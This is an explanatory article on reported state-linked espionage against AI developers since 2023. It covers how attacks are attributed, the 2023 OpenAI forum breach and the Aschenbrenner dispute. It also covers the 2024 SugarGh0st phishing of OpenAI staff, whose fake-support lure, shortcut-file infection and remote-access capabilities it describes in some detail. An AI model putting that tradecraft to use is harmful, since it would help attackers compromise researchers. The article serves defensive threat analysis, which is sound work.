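# Reported state-linked targeting of AI developers and AI researchers since 2023

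## What AI companies hold that states want, and how operations are attributed

State-linked targeting of AI developers means attempts by, for or with the help of a government to obtain information from companies that build artificial intelligence or from people who work on it. Since 2023, companies, security firms, prosecutors and newspapers have described a small number of such attempts and have connected several of them with China. Some have been tied to a government much more firmly than others, and "state-linked" here means only that a named source has drawn the link. Many of the cases involve AI labs, the companies and institutes that train leading models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

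The earliest case is a 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal forum, which OpenAI did not believe was carried out by a state. An email campaign in 2024 targeted AI experts and OpenAI staff, and in another in 2026, hackers posed as AI policy figures. US prosecutors charged a Google engineer with taking AI files to China. In 2026, a recording device was found at OpenAI. Other reports concern Nvidia's chief executive, staff of the data company Palantir, and job applicants with false identities. Chinese AI companies have also copied the outputs of American models on a huge scale, which requires no break-in.

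### What a lab holds

Of the assets AI companies hold, model weights get the most attention. These are the numbers learned in training that make up a finished AI model, and anyone with the file and the necessary chips can run the model. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) noted that in some cases this would give a thief full use of a model at a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. The thief could also remove the safeguards. The weights are normally stored on servers, so a thief must break into those servers or corrupt someone with access, then move a large file out without setting off an alarm. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary of a report by the research organization RAND, counts 38 distinct routes to the file and five levels of defense against them. A rival can get some of the same benefit without the file through distillation, training one model on the outputs of another.

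The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This does not rule out thefts that were undetected, unconfirmed or undisclosed. SecurityWeek pointed out in 2024 that a skilled intruder can copy weights without altering the original file, so the owner may never know.

Algorithmic secrets are unpublished knowledge of how to train or run models well. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), describes secrets that range from tricks a researcher could explain in a few sentences to training systems of tens of thousands of lines of code. They exist in code, documents, messages and people's heads. Participants in the RAND workshop thought that even a very important one could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

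The value of a lab's methods depends on who gets them. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, the method that made chatbots usable. A rival that learned of this method before publication could have improved every model it trained from then on, but would not have gained a model to run. It would still have needed chips, data and engineers, and some secrets lose their value within weeks because another lab finds them independently. A state with a strong AI industry therefore has more use for a lab's methods than a state without one, which would benefit more from a model's weights.

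The RAND team lists 44 ways of acquiring such secrets. Six were not on the earlier list for weights, including drawing out an employee in conversation, approaching former staff, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and surveillance inside the building. The experts RAND consulted were most concerned about human intelligence, which means recruiting and handling people as sources. These are the judgments of 20 specialists, only one of whom had expertise in AI research, about what attackers could do rather than what they have done.

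Source code overlaps with algorithmic secrets, since a training recipe often exists as code. Developers keep parts of it on their own machines, so one infected laptop may expose much of it. Stolen code will show a competent engineer how the lab builds a model and may expose weaknesses that help with a later intrusion, but code alone will not give a thief a working model. Training data is bulkier, and much of it comes from the public web, where any rival can collect it. A thief would mainly want the licensed or specially commissioned material and the lab's methods for cleaning and selecting data.

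Customers' conversations and a company's internal plans are useful for traditional espionage, though they would do little to help anyone build a model. People type contracts, medical worries and company code into chatbots. One stolen password exposes one user's history, while a breach at the lab or a supplier could expose many. Email accounts and shared documents hold business and policy plans, such as release dates, chip orders and what a company intends to ask of a government on export controls. These plans go out of date quickly, but before they do, a trade negotiator may want them more than an engineer would.

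Access to people is valuable mainly because it leads to everything else states want. The methods RAND lists include bribery, extortion, seduction and placing a candidate in a job. An insider, meaning an employee or contractor who misuses their work access, can take whatever their role allows. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warned that ordinary background checks may not keep out capable, state-aligned infiltrators. Even a researcher who knows no secrets has some value, because messages from their real account make the next deception more convincing.

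### From a suspicious email to a named country

Many operations begin with phishing, the use of deceptive messages to get people to open a file or give up a password. In spear phishing, the attacker writes the message for a few chosen people. Credential phishing leads the victim to a login page that the attacker controls. A malicious attachment may instead install a remote access trojan (RAT), software that lets an outsider watch and control the infected computer.

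Security firms learn of such attacks largely through telemetry, the data they receive from the products their customers use. Their analysts sort the traces into threat clusters, which are sets of hacking activity grouped under one label because the tools, servers or targets match. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has published the rules its analysts follow. They can create a cluster without knowing who was responsible. For example, it is enough if one bank receives a phishing email with a malicious file, a second bank reports an infection with the identical file, and a blog post connects that file to a phishing campaign.

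Analysts must be confident that a single actor is responsible before they promote a cluster to a "temporary threat group". They normally watch the cluster for at least six months, comparing how the attackers configure servers, reuse code and pick victims. A permanent name requires high confidence and strong evidence from several reliable sources, covering the adversary, its tools, its infrastructure and its victims. Analysts also grade each source from A to F for reliability and each piece of information from 1 to 6 for credibility. They check whether the attackers might have chosen their victims to implicate someone else.

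Attributing attacks to a country takes more than the evidence above, which only links them to one another. Confidence can build slowly, as it did with a remote access trojan (RAT) called SugarGh0st. In November 2023 Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the technology company Cisco, judged with high confidence that SugarGh0st was a customized version of an older trojan, Gh0st RAT. According to Anvilogic, Talos had only low confidence that the attackers were Chinese-speaking, based on Simplified Chinese characters in the decoy files' metadata and the popularity of Gh0st RAT among Chinese hackers. Talos raised this to medium confidence in June 2024, citing the attackers' language preferences, their Gh0st variants and targets that included several foreign ministries. Proofpoint's *Security Brief*, on the use of SugarGh0st against American AI experts, confirmed the language traces but added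 no other evidence for the attribution.

The evidence of a link to the Chinese state is only suggestive. According to Dark Reading, a Chinese group released Gh0st RAT on the open web in March 2008, so anyone could have obtained it since, and Unit 42 treats common tools as weak indicators. Language doesn't show who employs the operators either, because Chinese speakers might work for an intelligence service, a contractor, a criminal gang or themselves. The Record went further than Talos when it wrote that the use of Gh0st RAT suggested links to "Chinese state-backed operations".

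The last step in attribution, concluding that a group works for a state, often depends on who the victims are and who would want what they have. Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) describes TA419, a group behind phishing emails to AI policy experts, as "China-aligned". The firm based that view on the group's malware, its servers and a choice of targets that fits the priorities of Chinese intelligence, according to *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026). "Aligned" is a weaker claim than "employed", and a state's interest in the emails does not prove its involvement, since a competitor or a freelance thief looking for a buyer may want them too. Pay records, intercepted orders or a defector's testimony would show whether a group works for a state, but governments can obtain these much more easily than security firms can.

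### Why one group has several names

Marketing explains some of the variety in names, but Sophos' *Threat Intelligence Executive Report* (2025) gives a better reason, which is that each firm names what its own analysts observe, and different firms observe different things. Microsoft calls one Chinese-linked group Volt Typhoon, while the security firm CrowdStrike calls it Vanguard Panda, and it is also known as Bronze Silhouette, as Security Boulevard's *Microsoft, CrowdStrike Partner to Bring Clarity to Threat Actor Identities* (2025) explains. Some names include an attribution. In Microsoft's system "Typhoon" indicates China, so anyone who repeats the name repeats the attribution. CrowdStrike (2025) and Microsoft announced in June 2025 that they would map their names onto each other's. Microsoft called the result a starting point for translation between naming systems, a modest description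 that is probably right because two firms' clusters may overlap without being identical.

Talos uses the name SneakyChef for the users of SugarGh0st, and Proofpoint uses UNK_SweetSpecter for the cluster it saw. Both firms observed the same control domain, the internet address through which the attackers commanded infected machines, so the activity they saw was clearly related. The shared domain does not establish that the two names cover exactly the same people.

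Proofpoint puts the prefix UNK_ on clusters that are still developing and that its analysts have not observed enough to give a numbered "TA" name, such as TA419. The prefix marks uncertainty about who the attackers are, not about whether the attack happened. (Unit 42 uses the same three letters to mark an unknown motive.) Firms can be slow to merge clusters even when they closely resemble each other. Proofpoint's *10 Things I Hate About Attribution* describes two sets of attacks with highly similar emails and server arrangements, which its analysts still track separately as TA829 and UNK_GreenSec. According to SecurityBrief UK's *Proofpoint links TA829 & UNK_GreenSec in cybercrime overlap* (2025), the resemblance might mean that two groups cooperate, that they rent services from the same supplier, or that they are one group trying something new.

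### A ladder of evidence

The claims in the cases come from six kinds of source, listed here from the least open to testing to the most.

| Source of the claim | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous sources in a newspaper | People whom a reporter found credible gave this account | Whether they had full knowledge, and what motives they had |
| A company's own statement | What the company acknowledges happened on its systems | Whatever it missed or chose to omit, and usually who did it |
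| A security firm's telemetry | Particular messages, files and servers existed, and who received them | Attacks on people outside its view, and who gave the orders |
| A government's public attribution | Officials accept responsibility for an accusation, perhaps with secret intelligence behind it | The evidence itself, if it stays secret, and any political motive |
| A criminal charge | Prosecutors allege specific acts by a named person | Whether the person is guilty |
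| A conviction | The person committed the crime, to the standard of a criminal court | A government's role, unless the offense required proof of one |

A more authoritative source of attribution can be less informative on some questions. A company that has searched its own logs may know far more about what an intruder accessed than a government that names the culprit. A conviction may establish what an employee copied but reveal little about who wanted it. Under US law, economic espionage means stealing trade secrets while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its agent, so a jury can convict without proof that the government asked for the material.

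In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of copying American models' abilities through distillation. In their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies wrote that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". This is a weaker accusation than saying the government ordered the copying, and "likely" leaves even its awareness uncertain.

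Deccan Chronicle's *Chinese Hackers Impersonated Ex-US Official to Steal Emails From AI Experts* (2026) is a Reuters story that other outlets also ran. Its account of TA419 comes from one security firm, so republication does not make it better supported. Reuters did independently identify one of the people who received the emails. The story also includes Beijing's long-standing denial that it conducts cyberespionage.

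### Targeted, reached, entered, stolen from

Headlines about hacking tend to blur four outcomes. Attackers have *targeted* a lab or person when they choose that target and make an attempt. They have *reached* the target when their email, phone call or job application gets to someone who could respond. They have *entered* when they gain working access, for instance by running a remote access trojan (RAT) on a computer or opening an account with a stolen password. They have *stolen from* the target only when they have taken information out.

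Targeting, entry and theft each require different evidence. A mail filter's records can show that attackers targeted someone, and often whether the message arrived. When Proofpoint reports that a campaign involved fewer than ten people, it is counting targets. Showing entry requires examining the computer or account. To show theft, investigators need records of data leaving, or they have to find the stolen material elsewhere. A company that has "found no evidence" of theft may have complete logs or hardly any. An insider already has access, so the dispute is usually about what that person took and for whom. If someone overheard a secret or coaxed it out of somebody in conversation, there may be no log to check.

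## The 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal forum

Early in 2023, someone broke into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of the company's newest technology from an online forum where employees discussed it. The breach became public on July 4, 2024, when Cade Metz of the New York Times reported it, citing two anonymous people familiar with the incident. The fullest version of the story is the syndicated text in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024).

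According to that account, the intruder entered OpenAI's systems and stole from them. The intruder did not get into the separate systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models, where the weights would have been.

### Whom OpenAI told

OpenAI executives told employees about the breach at an all-hands meeting in San Francisco in April 2023 and also informed the board of directors. They decided not to announce it publicly because the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners. They did not consider the incident a threat to national security because they believed the intruder was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. OpenAI did not inform the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

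Two later summaries, Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach* and Jackson's (2024) *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*, gave the belief about the intruder as the reason for not going to law enforcement. Metz reported both but did not say that one led to the other. The connection is plausible, but breaking into a company's computers is a crime whoever does it, and OpenAI may have had other reasons for keeping quiet.

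The executives' two stated reasons were about whose data the intruder took and who the intruder was. Neither has much to do with what the stolen details might be worth to a competitor.

Most later coverage repeated the Times. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI's Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024), for example, is a Reuters summary written before OpenAI had replied to the agency's questions. OpenAI's own statements are better confirmation. A spokesperson told Fox Business that the company had "identified and fixed the underlying security issue" and had told its board and employees the year before, and Jackson received almost the same words by email. OpenAI therefore acknowledges the incident, but the description of what the intruder took still depends on the two anonymous sources.

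### Why people cite it as evidence about states

The breach has not been shown to be a state intrusion. The only reported attribution came from OpenAI's executives, became public secondhand, and points away from a government. It is not known how the executives reached that conclusion. The FBI might have been able to test it against other cases, whereas a company mostly sees its own logs. The executives may still be right, and nobody has produced evidence that a government was involved. No later public account appears to have named the intruder, explained how they got in, or traced the material to a rival.

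The breach still raised fears among some OpenAI employees that China or another adversary could steal technology that was then mostly a tool for work and research but might eventually endanger US national security. The Times called it "not unreasonable" to suspect Chinese links in hacks of American technology companies, and pointed to recent testimony by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, about Chinese hackers who had used Microsoft's systems to attack federal networks. The testimony is a reason to consider China a possible culprit in such hacks generally, but it is not evidence of who read OpenAI's forum.

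The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, wrote in *OpenAI's Undisclosed Security Breach* (2024) that news of the breach should seriously concern policymakers. Ten days later, five members of the U.S. Senate (2024) cited the Times report in a letter to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. They asked how the company would stop "malicious actors or foreign adversaries" from stealing a model, research or intellectual property, and whether employees had raised concerns about its cybersecurity. The senators did not allege that a state had carried out the breach. Ilia Kolochenko, a cybersecurity lawyer, claimed in an email to Jackson that state-backed groups and mercenaries were "aggressively targeting" AI companies, but the remarks Jackson quoted include no example.

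### Aschenbrenner's memo and dismissal

Much of the attention went to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former employee who had worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which the company launched in 2023 to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people. According to the Times, he sent the board a memo after the breach, arguing that OpenAI was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets.

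OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024. *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* (Woo and Palazzolo) reported that he was one of two researchers dismissed over alleged leaks, and that it was unclear what either had leaked. *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) later said the alleged leak was to journalists, which doesn't match Aschenbrenner's version.

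Aschenbrenner gave his account in a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that in 2023 he had written a memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to protect model weights or key algorithmic secrets from foreign actors. He showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of leaders, who he said mostly found it helpful. After "a major security incident" a few weeks later, he sent the memo to a couple of board members. He said leadership was unhappy about this and the human resources department gave him a formal warning. He also said someone from the department told him it was racist and unconstructive to worry about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party.

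Aschenbrenner said the alleged leak was a document of his own ideas about preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do anything a human brain can do. He had shared it with three outside researchers for feedback, which he called normal practice at OpenAI at the time. When he asked what in it was confidential, he said, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner thought this was harmless because OpenAI had already announced a four-year planning horizon for the superalignment team. He said OpenAI also accused him of not being forthcoming during its investigation and of discussing policy with outsiders in ways it disliked. He also said the company told him it was firing him, rather than warning him again, because of the earlier warning over the memo.

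OpenAI did not respond when the newsletter Transformer asked about this for its article *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. A month later, OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the Times that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation". She added that OpenAI disagreed with many of his claims about its work, including his descriptions of its security.

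These two accounts conflict less than they appear to. Bourgeois denied that Aschenbrenner's concerns led to his dismissal, while Aschenbrenner attributed it to a warning he had received for taking those concerns to the board. Managers could sincerely have welcomed the concerns and still objected to his taking them to the board. Aschenbrenner conceded to Patel that he had not always been diplomatic. *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* (Goldman, 2025) reports that a current OpenAI researcher found his readiness to anger senior people in meetings alarming. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who overlapped with him at OpenAI, remembered him as someone who took responsibility for a project that others had let languish.

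OpenAI also had a legitimate reason to be careful about how staff discussed China. Federal and California law prohibit it from refusing to employ people because of their nationality, and its head of security, Matt Knight, told the Times that the company needed "the best and brightest minds". That doesn't justify the remark Aschenbrenner attributed to human resources, if anyone made it.

OpenAI and Aschenbrenner both had something to gain from being believed. OpenAI had its reputation to protect, while Aschenbrenner published a long essay on AGI and national security in the same month as the interview and launched a hedge fund based on the same ideas. The fund managed more than $1.5 billion by October 2025, according to Goldman. By Aschenbrenner's account, though, the memo came before both the essay and the fund. Whether he was fairly dismissed is also a separate question from whether OpenAI's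 security was good.

The dates are also a problem. The Times wrote that Aschenbrenner had alluded to the forum breach on the podcast, presumably meaning the "major security incident" that made him go to the board. But Bourgeois said that OpenAI had dealt with the breach and told the board about it before Aschenbrenner joined the company. If she is right, the breach cannot have happened a few weeks after he wrote a memo as an employee. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a copy of the Times report, leaves out the last sentence of her reply, so its readers had no way to notice the conflict.

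Aschenbrenner may have meant another incident that neither he nor OpenAI has described. This has some support from a footnote to Patel's transcript, according to which an item previously linked at that point was not the incident Aschenbrenner had in mind. The footnote does not identify the item. Alternatively, one side may have the order of events wrong. Either way, Morris had little basis for writing that the breach "led" Aschenbrenner to send the memo. The Times had written only that he sent it afterwards.

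### If an individual could do it, could a state?

GZERO Media's *Oh BTW, OpenAI got hacked and didn't tell us* described the worry among OpenAI's staff that if a private individual could breach the company's systems, a foreign adversary like China could too.

This is mostly right as a point about capability. An intelligence service can use nearly any method available to a lone hacker, and it can also buy undisclosed software flaws, recruit employees and wait for years. The breach is consistent with Aschenbrenner's claim in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, that AI labs could barely defend themselves against "scriptkiddies", amateurs who run attack tools that other people wrote.

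How strongly the breach suggests that a state could also have got in depends on how the intruder did it. If the forum was open to anyone who guessed a weak password, a state could have got in the same way. If the intruder was, say, a former employee whose account still worked, very few people could have used that route, and a state would have had to find another. OpenAI says it fixed the flaw. Other flaws probably remained, as they do at any large company, but this breach is not evidence of them.

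The forum breach is also weak evidence about the security of OpenAI's models, because a company can protect its weights much more heavily than its staff discussions. Nobody has reported whether the intruder tried to get beyond the forum. Google DeepMind's assessment of its own security is a better reason for concern about weights. Aschenbrenner, who believed that the weights were poorly protected as well, thought DeepMind probably had the best security of any lab. He noted that it placed itself at level 0 on a scale where level 4 offered some chance against the most capable states.

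*Situational Awareness* suggested that China's leaders were probably not yet convinced of AGI's importance and so had not made their greatest effort to target AI labs. The same chapter quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who said he assumed that American labs were already "fully penetrated" and that China was downloading their research every night. The forum breach, apparently the work of an individual, does not confirm his assumption.

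OpenAI found out about this intruder, but a state's hackers would normally take more trouble to stay hidden. The lack of a known state intrusion at OpenAI in the same period is therefore only weak reassurance. In June 2024, Aschenbrenner predicted that American labs would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period has ended, but the prediction is hard to assess because such a leak might never become public.

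*Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, argues that the level of security at AI companies matters even though they are a long way from being able to keep out a determined state. States differ in skill, and even the most capable ones do not put their best people on every target. Closing the holes that an individual can find would at least force a government to spend more.

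### What forum posts reveal that weights do not

A weights file contains the result of training but very little of the reasoning behind it, so a thief will have trouble using it to work out how to build a better model. Researchers' discussions contain that reasoning. They may cover which methods the team tried, why it preferred one design, how much computing power a training run needed and what the company plans to do next. Failures are valuable too, since labs rarely publish them and a rival could otherwise spend months repeating the same experiments. Posts also show who works on what, which is useful to anyone choosing a researcher to recruit or deceive. Researchers talk about much of this in person as well, which is one reason the recording device found at OpenAI in 2026 caused concern.

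Nobody has said publicly which of these things the stolen posts contained. Aschenbrenner's dispute with OpenAI gives some idea of what the company's staff considered sensitive. Before sending his document to outsiders, he removed a reference to a future cluster, a large group of chips for training models, but the company still objected to the line about its planning dates. Ordinary internal discussion at an AI lab must contain many such details.

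In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought that secrets of this kind needed protection sooner than weights did. He wrote in *Situational Awareness* that stealing GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's best models, would not have helped China much without the methods used to build it, whereas labs were already developing the methods for the next generation of models. He estimated that better algorithms improve the efficiency of computing power by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly 3.2 times. At that rate, two years of progress would be worth a cluster 10 times as large, and four years a cluster 100 times as large. The eight-month halving seen up to 2023 implies a similar rate, about 2.8 times a year. He estimated that a single year's lead was worth about as much as American export controls on chips, which he thought raised Chinese labs' computing costs perhaps threefold.

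Those figures are for a rival that obtains every advance over the whole period. A rival that breached a forum would obtain some fraction of those advances, and nobody can say what fraction without seeing the posts.

Patel doubted that stolen ideas were worth so much. He asked why Chinese researchers would not find an idea themselves if it fits on the back of a napkin. If success depends on the intuition of a few exceptional people, he argued, a thief would need to hire those people. He also pointed out that export controls leave Chinese labs with somewhat different chips, so they would have to rewrite parts of what they stole. Aschenbrenner replied that the basic approach is quick to explain, but making it work takes many details that are not obvious in advance.

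Both points seem right, and together they suggest that the forum would have been most useful to a team that already understood the basic approach and was stuck on the details. The Times reported in July 2024 that Chinese companies were building systems nearly as powerful as the leading American ones, so China certainly had engineers who could have used such material. By then, however, the OpenAI staff's posts from early 2023 were more than a year old.

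## SweetSpecter's 2024 phishing of AI experts and OpenAI staff

In May 2024, a hacking group that OpenAI calls SweetSpecter emailed some of the company's employees an attachment that concealed SugarGh0st, a remote access trojan (RAT). Security firms had been following the group's malware for months and had seen it in attacks on governments. The emails to OpenAI appear to have failed, and the company described them publicly that October.

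### From foreign ministries to AI experts

Cisco Talos first reported SugarGh0st in November 2023, after finding four samples from a campaign that had probably started that August. One went to Uzbekistan's foreign ministry with a decoy document about a presidential decree. The other three had decoys in Korean: a fake Microsoft account notice, a guide to repairing computers, and a cryptocurrency article copied from a Korean news site.

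The next target was a government agency in Kazakhstan. In late December 2023, someone created a Yahoo address resembling a government press officer's and used it to send SugarGh0st to the agency's staff, with New Year's greetings as the decoy. The country's State Technical Service (STS) described this as a mass phishing campaign in *SugarGh0st RAT attacks Kazakhstan* (2024).

By June 2024, Cisco Talos had named the group SneakyChef and listed many more possible targets, including the foreign ministries of Angola, India, Kazakhstan, Latvia and Turkmenistan, two other Angolan ministries and the Saudi embassy in Abu Dhabi. Talos had low confidence in this list because it inferred the targets from the decoys' contents. Most of the decoys were scans of government papers that did not seem to be available online. The group may have stolen them in earlier break-ins, although Talos did not say so.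 Talos also found the group sending a second trojan, SpiceRAT, from the same email address as SugarGh0st.

Proofpoint saw only a handful of SugarGh0st campaigns between November 2023 and May 2024. They targeted an American telecommunications company, an international media organization, a government organization in South Asia and, in May, a group of AI experts. The May campaign targeted fewer than 10 people, all of whom appeared to have a direct connection to one leading American AI organization. Almost all of the email addresses in these campaigns appeared to be public, so the attackers did not need inside knowledge to find their targets.

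### How the attack worked

The sender used a free email account and claimed to be a ChatGPT user who wanted help with problems. According to Dark Reading's *US AI Experts Targeted in SugarGh0st RAT Campaign* (2024), the sender asked the recipient to answer the questions in an attached document or forward them to the right technical staff.

The second option, forwarding the email, may have been more useful to the attackers. People whose addresses are public do not necessarily have access to a lab's code or training systems, but an email they forwarded to an engineer would have arrived as a message from a colleague. The story was also believable, because people who work on ChatGPT can expect strangers to write to them when it goes wrong.

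The attachment was a zip archive containing a Windows shortcut, a small file that normally opens a program or document stored somewhere else. This shortcut contained code. If the recipient clicked on it, a Word document would appear, listing what looked like error and service messages from ChatGPT, more or less as the email had promised. Meanwhile, a hidden script would decrypt SugarGh0st, start it, and set it to run again each time the user logged in.

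SugarGh0st would then contact the attackers' server every 10 seconds and send a description of the computer. Cisco Talos found that the malware's operators could record keystrokes, take screenshots, watch through the webcam, search and copy files, run any command and wipe the computer's event logs. The version in the May 2024 emails accepted fewer commands, according to Proofpoint, but it could still log keystrokes and send out data. On an AI researcher's computer, those functions might have been enough to collect passwords and read internal discussions like those on the forum.

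The technique was fairly basic. Proofpoint described neither the malware nor the steps for installing it as technically sophisticated. The recipient had to open an archive and click the file inside it, and the malware ran only on Windows. The group seems to have put more effort into choosing a few people and giving them a plausible reason to click. Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024) called such a precise and limited campaign rare.

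### Work inboxes and personal accounts

According to OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024), a "credible source" outside OpenAI told the company in May 2024 that the source's security team had seen SweetSpecter emailing malicious attachments to the work and personal accounts of some OpenAI employees. OpenAI then contacted the employees it believed the group had targeted and found that its existing security controls had kept the emails out of their corporate inboxes.

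OpenAI did not identify the source, as The Washington Times (2024) noted. Proofpoint is an obvious candidate because it supplied the picture of the email in OpenAI's report. Another is Yahoo, whose threat team both Proofpoint and Talos thanked. A mail provider can see messages to and from private accounts that never pass through an employer's systems.

It is less clear what happened to the emails sent to personal accounts. OpenAI said that the attempts on both corporate and personal addresses were unsuccessful and that its security mechanisms had blocked the emails before they reached "employee inboxes". But a company's mail filter does not normally protect employees' private accounts, and OpenAI's more specific finding covered only corporate email. The company did not say whether the private mail providers had blocked the messages, whether anyone had opened one, or whether it had checked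 employees' own computers.

SweetSpecter targeted OpenAI's employees and may have reached some of them at their private email addresses. It probably didn't infect any of their computers, since OpenAI spoke to the people targeted and reported no infections. There is no evidence that the group broke into a computer or stole anything.

OpenAI's reliance on a tip also suggests that attempts like this are easy to miss. Corporate mail filters routinely block suspicious messages, but blocking a message does not reveal who sent it. OpenAI's filters seem to have stopped these emails without anyone at the company realizing that they came from a group suspected of spying on foreign ministries. Other AI companies may have blocked similar emails and never learned who sent them.

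### The group's ChatGPT accounts

OpenAI had an advantage over most phishing targets because the attackers used its product. While examining the servers behind the campaign, its investigators found a cluster of ChatGPT accounts connected to the same infrastructure. An outside source judged that the accounts probably belonged to SweetSpecter, and OpenAI banned them. Its security teams used ChatGPT to sort, translate and summarize the account holders' prompts.

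OpenAI published 12 examples of the requests. Many were basic research, such as questions about weaknesses in various applications, how to find systems with a notorious flaw in the logging software Log4j, and how people build tools that scan the whole internet. Other requests were closer to an attack, such as one for help finding ways to exploit a prominent car manufacturer's systems. The users also asked for help with code to send text messages to numbers of their choice.

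Two of the examples were about deceiving people. In one, the users asked which themes would interest government employees and what to name an attachment so filters would not block it. In the other, they supplied a job recruitment message and asked for variations.

These requests suggest that AI was one of several interests. None of the 12 examples mentions AI labs, models or chips, and none is a draft of the fake support request. OpenAI published only a selection, so it may have left out requests about itself. Still, a group asking about government officials, a carmaker and job seekers at around the same time does not look like a team dedicated to stealing AI secrets. It could be a contractor with several customers or an intelligence unit with many assignments.

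OpenAI concluded that ChatGPT had not given the group any abilities it couldn't have gained from public sources. The company has an interest in saying this, but the examples support it, since a search engine could have answered most of the questions. By using ChatGPT, the group also gave OpenAI, one of its targets, a record of what it was working on. OpenAI may also have learned something about the users' identities from their account details and the times they were active, but it published no such information.

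### One campaign or two?

Proofpoint identified fewer than 10 targets, all connected to one organization that it never named. That organization was almost certainly OpenAI. Proofpoint and OpenAI both describe emails from May 2024 in which a supposed user reports problems with an AI tool, and in both reports the attachment has the same name and delivers the same trojan. OpenAI's report also includes Proofpoint's picture of the email and links to Proofpoint's brief as earlier research on the group. If the organization was not OpenAI, the attackers must have sent nearly the same email to another AI company's people in the same month, and Proofpoint must have left OpenAI's employees out of its count.

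Proofpoint and OpenAI describe the recipients somewhat differently. Proofpoint's brief begins by mentioning targets in academia, private industry and government, and Dark Reading described the victims the same way. OpenAI mentions only its employees. Proofpoint may have counted some outside researchers or advisers with ties to OpenAI whom OpenAI did not. Proofpoint identified the connections from public information, so it may also have been wrong about one or two people. Its figure covers only the emails it could see, so there may have been other recipients.

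A list of attempts against AI labs should therefore count this campaign once. OpenAI relied on its unnamed source's assessment and cited research by Talos, Proofpoint and Unit 42, so the two reports are also not independent evidence about who was responsible.

Two pieces of evidence suggest that the people who wrote to OpenAI were the same ones who had attacked the foreign ministries. According to Proofpoint, the shortcut file was nearly identical to files from Talos's research, including the false timestamps, but those files were public by then, so somebody else could have copied them. The servers are better evidence, because the control domain in the AI campaign had briefly shared a hosting address with a domain from the earlier attacks, which a copycat would have had trouble arranging.

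Cisco Talos discussed the newer domain in its section on SneakyChef's servers, which suggests that it thought one group was responsible. But it also described the AI campaign as a sign of SugarGh0st's "wider adoption", which could mean that someone else was using it too. A single group seems more likely.

### Two meanings of "SweetSpecter"

OpenAI wrote that SweetSpecter's earlier activity had focused on political entities in the Middle East, Africa and Asia, and linked to Unit 42's *Operation Diplomatic Specter*. *Operation Diplomatic Specter* describes a different operation in closely matching terms, and uses the name SweetSpecter for a piece of malware rather than a group. Unit 42 chose the name because the malware resembled SugarGh0st.

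| Name | Used by | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| SugarGh0st | Cisco Talos and others | The trojan sent to governments and to OpenAI staff |
| SneakyChef | Cisco Talos | The group that used SugarGh0st against governments |
| UNK_SweetSpecter | Proofpoint | The cluster behind the SugarGh0st campaigns it saw, including the one against AI experts |
| SweetSpecter | OpenAI | The group that emailed its staff and used ChatGPT |
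| SweetSpecter | Unit 42 | A different trojan, used by a group it now calls Phantom Taurus |

The hackers using the malware that Unit 42 named SweetSpecter had been spying on at least seven government entities since late 2022. They repeatedly got in through known flaws in mail servers, then searched whole mailboxes for diplomatic and military subjects. Unit 42 had good reasons for its high confidence that they worked on behalf of "Chinese state-aligned interests". They operated from infrastructure that, according to Unit 42, only Chinese state groups used. They also worked nine to five in China's time zone, left Mandarin comments in their files, and rented some of their servers from providers that Unit 42 identified as Chinese.

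The malware Unit 42 described and SugarGh0st store settings in some of the same places in Windows, and both label their campaigns by month and year. The same programmer may have worked on both, two groups may have had a common supplier, or one developer may have borrowed from another. Unit 42 noted the similarities but did not claim that the two trojans had the same users, and none of this evidence is about the people who wrote to OpenAI.

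The confusion has spread to reference works. FortiGuard Labs' entry *Sweet Specter* describes a single group that tried to phish OpenAI's staff and lists its tools as SugarGh0st and two of the trojans from Unit 42's investigation. It adds that the group is believed to have ties to well-known Chinese hacking groups, including two whose infrastructure Unit 42 had linked to its own case. The entry makes the evidence of a Chinese state link in the OpenAI case look much stronger than it is.

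### How good is the link to the Chinese state?

Without Unit 42's evidence, the case for a Chinese state link depends on language, tools and targets. The language evidence is thin. Cisco Talos found Simplified Chinese in the 2023 decoy files only in the names of the two users who had last edited them. One name was a phrase meaning roughly "sing lightly, croon", and the other seemed to be the name of a Chinese novelist. Such names are easy to fake, and the group forged other details, including the timestamps on its shortcut files, though there is no sign that it planted the names.

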